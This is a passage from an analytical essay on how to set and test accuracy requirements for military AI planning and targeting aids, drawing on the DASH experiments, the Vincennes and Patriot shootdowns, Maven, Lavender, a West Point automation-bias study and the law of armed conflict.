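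The third experiment also gave little evidence that developers had fixed the problem with cloud. The simulation didn't fully include weather, and the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A system could therefore score well and still choose the wrong sensor on a cloudy day.

None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software performed each step with 97% accuracy, the errors were independent and nobody caught any, only 67% of the final plans would be free of errors.

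The Air Force began combining steps in May 2026, when a follow-up experiment called MASH linked tools for three of them. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain says that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour without the tool, and that they completed five or six with it. The Air Force was still analysing the data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and he described only early trends in speed and the number of viable options. The latest DASH experiment, covered in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), also had no published accuracy figures. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund said that operators would face problems with "no perfect answer". A single percentage of viable plans will be even less informative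 for such problems.

### What an accuracy requirement can mean

When nobody knows the right plan, a buyer can require planning software to pass several limited tests, but not to be right 90% of the time.

The easiest requirement is that plans satisfy hard constraints, such as fuel, range and timing. A program can check every plan before anyone sees it, for example to confirm that an aircraft has enough fuel to reach the target and return. The checker should use separate code from the planner and, where possible, separate data, because an error in a shared fuel table would affect both. As with other rare errors, testing 299 varied problems without a violation would rule out a violation rate above 1%. A rule about infrared sensors and cloud could have caught the error Claude described, but only if someone had thought to write it.

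The buyer needs experts to rate qualities that no rule covers. These experts should be independent of the developers and should rate plans by people and by software, presented in the same format, without knowing which is which. In MASH, the operators served as expert evaluators while the developers sat behind them and changed the software in response. This arrangement is good for improving a tool but unsuitable for a final test, because the evaluators have helped to shape what they are judging.

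The percentage of plans on which raters agree can mislead when nearly every plan passes. If two experts each approve 97% of the plans, they will agree on about 94% by chance. Actual agreement of 95% would then give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.14, so the experts would hardly agree about which plans are bad. The test should include enough flawed plans to show whether the experts can recognise them.

War games can test how a plan performs against an opponent. The buyer should use a different simulation from the one that generated the plan, and human opponents who can change their approach between rounds. The results should include the worst outcomes as well as the average. If the battalion's road plan wins 46% of the time overall but only 10% of the time when the enemy guards the road, the commander needs both figures.

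The last requirement is that the options differ substantially. Ten arrangements that differ only in the position of one platoon are effectively one plan. A buyer could require three options, with at least half of the units placed differently between any two, using a count like the one in the Swedish system. The options should also have different weaknesses. Three plans that depend on the same bridge would all fail if it were lost, whereas three plans that each have a 30% chance of failing for unrelated reasons would all fail only 2.7% of the time.

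These tests measure only the software's output, so the buyer also needs a simulation with the intended staff and their real deadline. A specification might require that, when a particular type of staff has, for example, 20 minutes to choose a plan, independent experts judge no more than a set percentage of the chosen plans unworkable.

### How to use the time saved

Software that produces a plan in one minute instead of 19 gives the staff 18 minutes to check it, act sooner or work on other tasks. The captain in MASH described using the time for more tasks. That may be the right choice, but at five or six tasks an hour, the staff have only 10 to 12 minutes for each, including any checking.

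Whether staff should check the software's plans before acting depends on how often those plans are viable and how long the opportunity will last. Suppose that viable plans succeed and others fail, and that staff who check a plan accept 90% of the viable ones and 30% of the others. They go through the options until one passes. If 70% of the software's plans are viable, 87.5% of those that pass the check will be viable. If 97% are viable, checking raises the figure to 99%.

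Checking also takes time, during which the enemy may move. It is worthwhile only if the opportunity is likely enough to survive the delay. The table shows the minimum probability required, assuming the only loss from a missed opportunity is the success it would have brought.

| Viable plans before checking | A failed plan does no harm | A failed plan does twice as much harm as a success does good |
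|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 16% |
| 97% | 98% | 94% |

When failures would have serious consequences, staff using the weaker system should check even if the delay will usually lose them the opportunity. With the stronger system, they should act at once unless they are nearly certain the opportunity will last. A commander who wants to act quickly therefore needs good evidence that the 97% figure applies to the present problem, and the DASH experiments can't provide that evidence for a real operation.

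The table also applies only if the staff can recognise a bad plan. If they can't, checking only wastes time. An air officer who doesn't know what a ship's radar can do would do better to spend the 18 minutes calling a naval officer than rereading the plan.

Claims about speed need the same scrutiny. The vendor of Thunderforge, a US Defense Department project to bring AI into military planning, claims that it makes planning 36% faster. If that means 36% less time, a ten-hour process would take 6.4 hours. The figure does not show whether the plans are better or what staff do with the 3.6 hours saved.

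Headquarters can sometimes check a plan and still start early. If every remaining option requires the tanks to refuel and move to the same crossroads, the commander can order that immediately while the staff check the parts that differ. The units then get more time to prepare, and the staff can still easily correct a mistake they find in the next quarter of an hour.

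## Air defence and targeting

An air defence crew may have a minute to decide whether to fire and cannot undo a hit on the wrong aircraft, whereas a battalion can sometimes correct its plan after its tanks have started moving. Official inquiries describe two cases in which American crews shot down aircraft that posed no threat. Crew members on the cruiser Vincennes misreported correct sensor data, while Patriot missile crews believed software that had misclassified the aircraft.

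### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, mistaking it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the US military's own inquiry.

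| Interval before the decision to fire | Length |
|---|---|
| From the first detection of the aircraft | 7 min 5 s |
| From the captain's first warning of a possible threat | About 4 min |
| From the point where the captain had to decide | Under 1 min |
| From the first report that the aircraft was descending | 20 to 30 s |

Two mistakes made the airliner look hostile. The first involved Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft by radio and identifies it by its coded reply. An operator picked up a military code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was not sending it. He had to set by hand the distance from which his equipment received replies, and the setting did not move with the aircraft he had selected. He had set it to the distance of the airfield, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code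 never appeared again, but the air defence team went on treating the aircraft as an F-14.

The second mistake was about altitude. As the aircraft came close, a petty officer reported that it was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing. It was above 13,000 feet when the captain fired. The correct altitude was on the petty officer's screen and on the screen of the officer advising the captain. That officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to reports from people he knew to be reliable. Three others on watch also thought the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently or had only heard the petty officer say it, in which case their agreement added no evidence.

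The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision, but General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry doesn't support this account. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one was not an F-14. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but someone had to compare successive readings to work out that the aircraft was climbing.

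A stricter requirement for sensor accuracy would therefore not have prevented the error. Crowe instead recommended that the large shared screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and that the vital data appear there so the captain did not have to look back and forth between displays. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially those that arrive just before the captain fires. The captain had weakened that check by moving his best air defence officer to a seat beside him and leaving a less experienced officer in charge of the air defence team.

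### The displays the Navy built

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers in simulated missions made errors like those on the Vincennes. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information.

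The designers decided that the new software should organise the data and leave the decisions to the officers. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path. Another included an arrow showing whether the altitude was rising, steady or falling. A third showed which actions the ship's orders called for and when to take them. A fourth listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it, much as Miller later proposed for AI.

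Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of these displays. Each team worked through two scenarios with its usual equipment and two with the displays added. With the displays, the teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant.

None of these measures counts attacks on neutral aircraft, the error that led to the programme. A crew that defends itself more often could make that error more often. The teams used all the panels together, so the experiment can't show which ones helped. Officers disliked a panel that compared each aircraft with templates of known threats, and the designers dropped it.

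The Navy also wanted to know what displays and training could do together. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned to compare eight teams that had the displays and about five and a half hours of training with eight teams that had neither. The trained teams would replay scenarios and pause them at difficult moments. At one such moment, an aircraft is close enough to hit the ship but is still in its own country's airspace, where the rules don't yet allow a warning. A team that has discussed this beforehand has less to work out when it happens. However, this comparison could not separate the effect of the training from that of the displays.

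### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents.

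The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the most detail about one of them. A Tornado with a crew of two was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's IFF, got no reply and fired.

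If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered threats in general and gave little attention to false alarms. The crew also needed criteria suited to the missiles Iraq was known to have, but the software's criteria were broad because they had to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

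The battery's crew also lacked independent evidence of the aircraft's identity. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning the two men aboard. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. The investigators thought that a better view of the surrounding traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

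Patriot performed very well by the usual measures of accuracy. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counts eight of those engagements as successes and one as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If each sortie counts as one chance to make a mistake, two wrongful engagements give a false alarm rate of about 0.005% and an accuracy above 99.99%. Yet two of the 11 targets engaged in these figures, or 18%, were friendly aircraft.

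A system with a false alarm rate of one in 41,000 sorties would still be expected to shoot down one friendly aircraft in a war of that size. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 123,000 friendly flights without an error to rule out a higher rate. The sortie count is only a rough guide, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Board estimates that there were millions of possible encounters. Armies can't run that many live tests, so they have to rely partly on simulation and on safeguards that don't depend on the classifier, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

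The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. More control helps only if operators have the skill and information to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

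A display could help by showing the crew how long they can safely wait before firing. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot crew had used more of the minute they had. During a mass attack, waiting before firing at every target could let missiles through, so commanders need different rules for heavy attacks and for quiet periods with many friendly flights.

### Maven

Air defence software usually helps crews respond to something already approaching, while other military software helps staff find targets to attack. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, since a label on a vehicle in a photograph is a more limited claim than a proposal to attack it. The Maven Smart System, for which Palantir is the main contractor, combines image recognition with other data to help American forces identify targets.

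The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30%, which shows that an average can hide much lower accuracy in some weather. These figures cover only one kind of target and an older version of the software, so they don't establish how accurate Maven is now.

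People who are right 84% of the time can still benefit from a system that is right 60% of the time, but only if they are more than 3.5 times as likely to switch to correct advice when they are wrong as to switch to wrong advice when they are right. This follows from the formula given earlier for a person who forms an opinion before seeing advice. In snow, the ratio would have to be above 12 if people's own accuracy stayed the same, but their accuracy would probably fall too, which would lower the required ratio. The formula also leaves out Maven's main attraction, its ability to search far more images than any staff could look at.

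Reports on the use of Maven concentrate on speed and scale. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Citing Bloomberg, they also report that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, where information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. The United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. None of these figures measures how many targets staff identified correctly.

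Maven is spreading quickly. *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that US commands now use it broadly. NATO's version received its first security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation can take 18 months on American networks. Because security accreditation establishes only that software can handle secret data safely, it doesn't show that an analyst will notice a wrong label in bad weather.

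### Lavender

The most disputed account of a system that nominates people as targets is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored Gaza residents by how likely each was to be a militant and marked as many as 37,000 people. By their account, the army allowed wide use of the list after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. Reviewers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

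The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues treat Lavender as a system that recommends targets, but they think early reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

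The existence of a tool called Lavender is therefore undisputed. The disagreement is about whether it nominated targets or only supplied information, how long people spent checking, and whether they checked independently. The 90% figure comes from the unnamed officers, and no public data supports it.

Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show who the other 10% are. If the list had 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong. If the figure came from a sample of 400 with 360 correct, the number of wrong names could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,600 to 4,800. The errors would fall mostly on people who look like militants in the data. According to +972, these included police officers, militants' relatives and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

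An average can also hide large differences in accuracy between the top and bottom of the list. Suppose the first 10,000 names are 96% correct and the next 10,000 are 84% correct. The whole list is then 90% correct, but a person in the second group is four times as likely to be listed by mistake as a person in the first. If a commander lowers the cut-off to get more targets, the accuracy measured in the earlier sample does not cover the people added.

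The officers who check a sample also need a reliable ground truth, because if they compare the software's answer with the same phone records it used, they may confirm its mistakes. Even a perfect check of the names would not cover other people killed in the strikes. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the person named and two relatives or neighbours. At 90% accuracy, ten of the 300 dead are people the software wrongly named, and 200 are people it never assessed.

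Large databases make the problem worse because they create more chances of a false match. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine, claims to hold 10 billion images. Wood and colleagues consider its reliability unclear. If software wrongly matched one image in a million, comparing one photograph with all 10 billion would produce about 10,000 false matches.

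A brief review helps only if it checks for likely errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and 95 of those belong to men. A reviewer who checks only that each target is male will remove five wrong names and leave 95. A person has then approved every name left on the list, but its accuracy has risen only from 90% to about 90.5%.

### The West Point experiment

To test how often military users would accept a wrong identification, Kahn and colleagues studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

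Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

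The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct compared with 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. Adjusting for practice scores makes it less likely that skill explains the whole difference in following wrong advice, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

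The results for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But only about half of the trials had correct advice, so this would mean people rejected roughly 90% of it. Given their practice scores, the cadets must already have agreed with much of that advice, so the 45% seems to include people who gave the right answer, saw the AI confirm it and kept it. That figure doesn't establish how much underreliance there was, or that the two groups were equally prone to it.

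Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public responded almost equally in both cases. The description had no connection with accuracy in this experiment. Although it is sensible to give more weight to a system that really is well tested, trained users can be misled by an undeserved claim of extensive testing.

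A buyer who tested this aid only on the public would have expected cadets to accept wrong advice twice as often as they did. Testing only cadets could also mislead a buyer, because their results may not apply to tired sergeants in the middle of a war. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, older officers and other branches of the military. They can't tell whether West Point's training caused the difference between cadets and the public, since the cadets differed in other ways and took the test three years later.

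The conditions were also unusual, because the advice was wrong half the time and nobody's life depended on the answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of overreliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Cadets who spent months using a system that was right 95% of the time might check its advice less.

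### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, sets no minimum accuracy for targeting software. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to nearby civilians, and call off an attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

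How much checking is feasible depends on the time available and on who sets the deadline. The captain of the Vincennes could not delay an approaching aircraft, but an army that plans to bomb a house can often spend another hour checking who lives there. If commanders give reviewers 20 seconds to check such a strike because they want a longer target list, it is hard to argue that more checking was impossible.

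The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. It doesn't define doubt as a percentage, so a 90% score can't determine whether doubt remains. A commander has to consider what the evidence shows about the particular person and whether more evidence would be easy to get.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Certain supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval because they may have to react faster than people can. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 directive as national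 policy.

The directive applies to weapon systems, so software that only passes a name to an analyst probably falls outside it. It is less clear whether the directive covers software that sends coordinates to a weapon when a person only presses a button to approve them. The person's role may be the same in both cases if the analyst approves nearly every name.

A similar question is whether advisory software needs a weapons review. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. One view is that advisory software is no more a weapon than a map or binoculars, and that reviewing every such tool would be unworkable. The other is that software which largely determines whom an army attacks is part of its method of warfare, even if it never fires anything.

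The second view is more convincing for software that nominates targets, because changing its cut-off score can change who dies. A review would have to cover both the code and how people use the system. The same version of Maven could be lawful when trained analysts can reject a target and unlawful under an order to strike everything above a certain score.

International commitments on automation bias are more general. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train users to understand a system's limits. A provisional UN text on autonomous weapons from May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias as far as possible. Neither specifies how often reviewers must catch an error.

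### Better compliance or nominal review

Supporters argue that such software can help armed forces obey the law. It can combine information that one analyst would miss, as the Patriot crew missed the wider air picture. CSET reports that coalition staffs track the restrictions each country places on its forces in "enormous spreadsheets". Software could check a proposed strike against all of these restrictions, and against a list of hospitals and schools, in seconds. Because these checks apply known rules, testers can measure how often the software gets them right.

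Kahn and colleagues cite several researchers who warn that operators may stop making real decisions and passively accept the software's output. Kahn and colleagues themselves attribute such failures mainly to human error and poor training, unless an army's procedures tell people to follow the software without thinking. But an army can produce the same result without such procedures by sending reviewers more targets than they can examine.

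If 20 reviewers each work ten hours a day, they have 200 hours in total. That allows two hours for each nomination if there are 100 a day, six minutes if there are 2,000, and 20 seconds if there are 36,000. The software and the reviewers are the same in all three cases, so whether the tool improves compliance depends largely on whether commanders use the time it saves to examine each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

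An army could settle much of this argument by measuring how often its reviewers catch wrong nominations. It could limit daily nominations to the number its staff can check, and test reviewers, separately from live strikes, on realistic past cases that include known errors. A test with 59 errors would show with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 95% of wrong nominations only if they caught all 59. If they approved most of the errors, commanders would know that human review added little protection.
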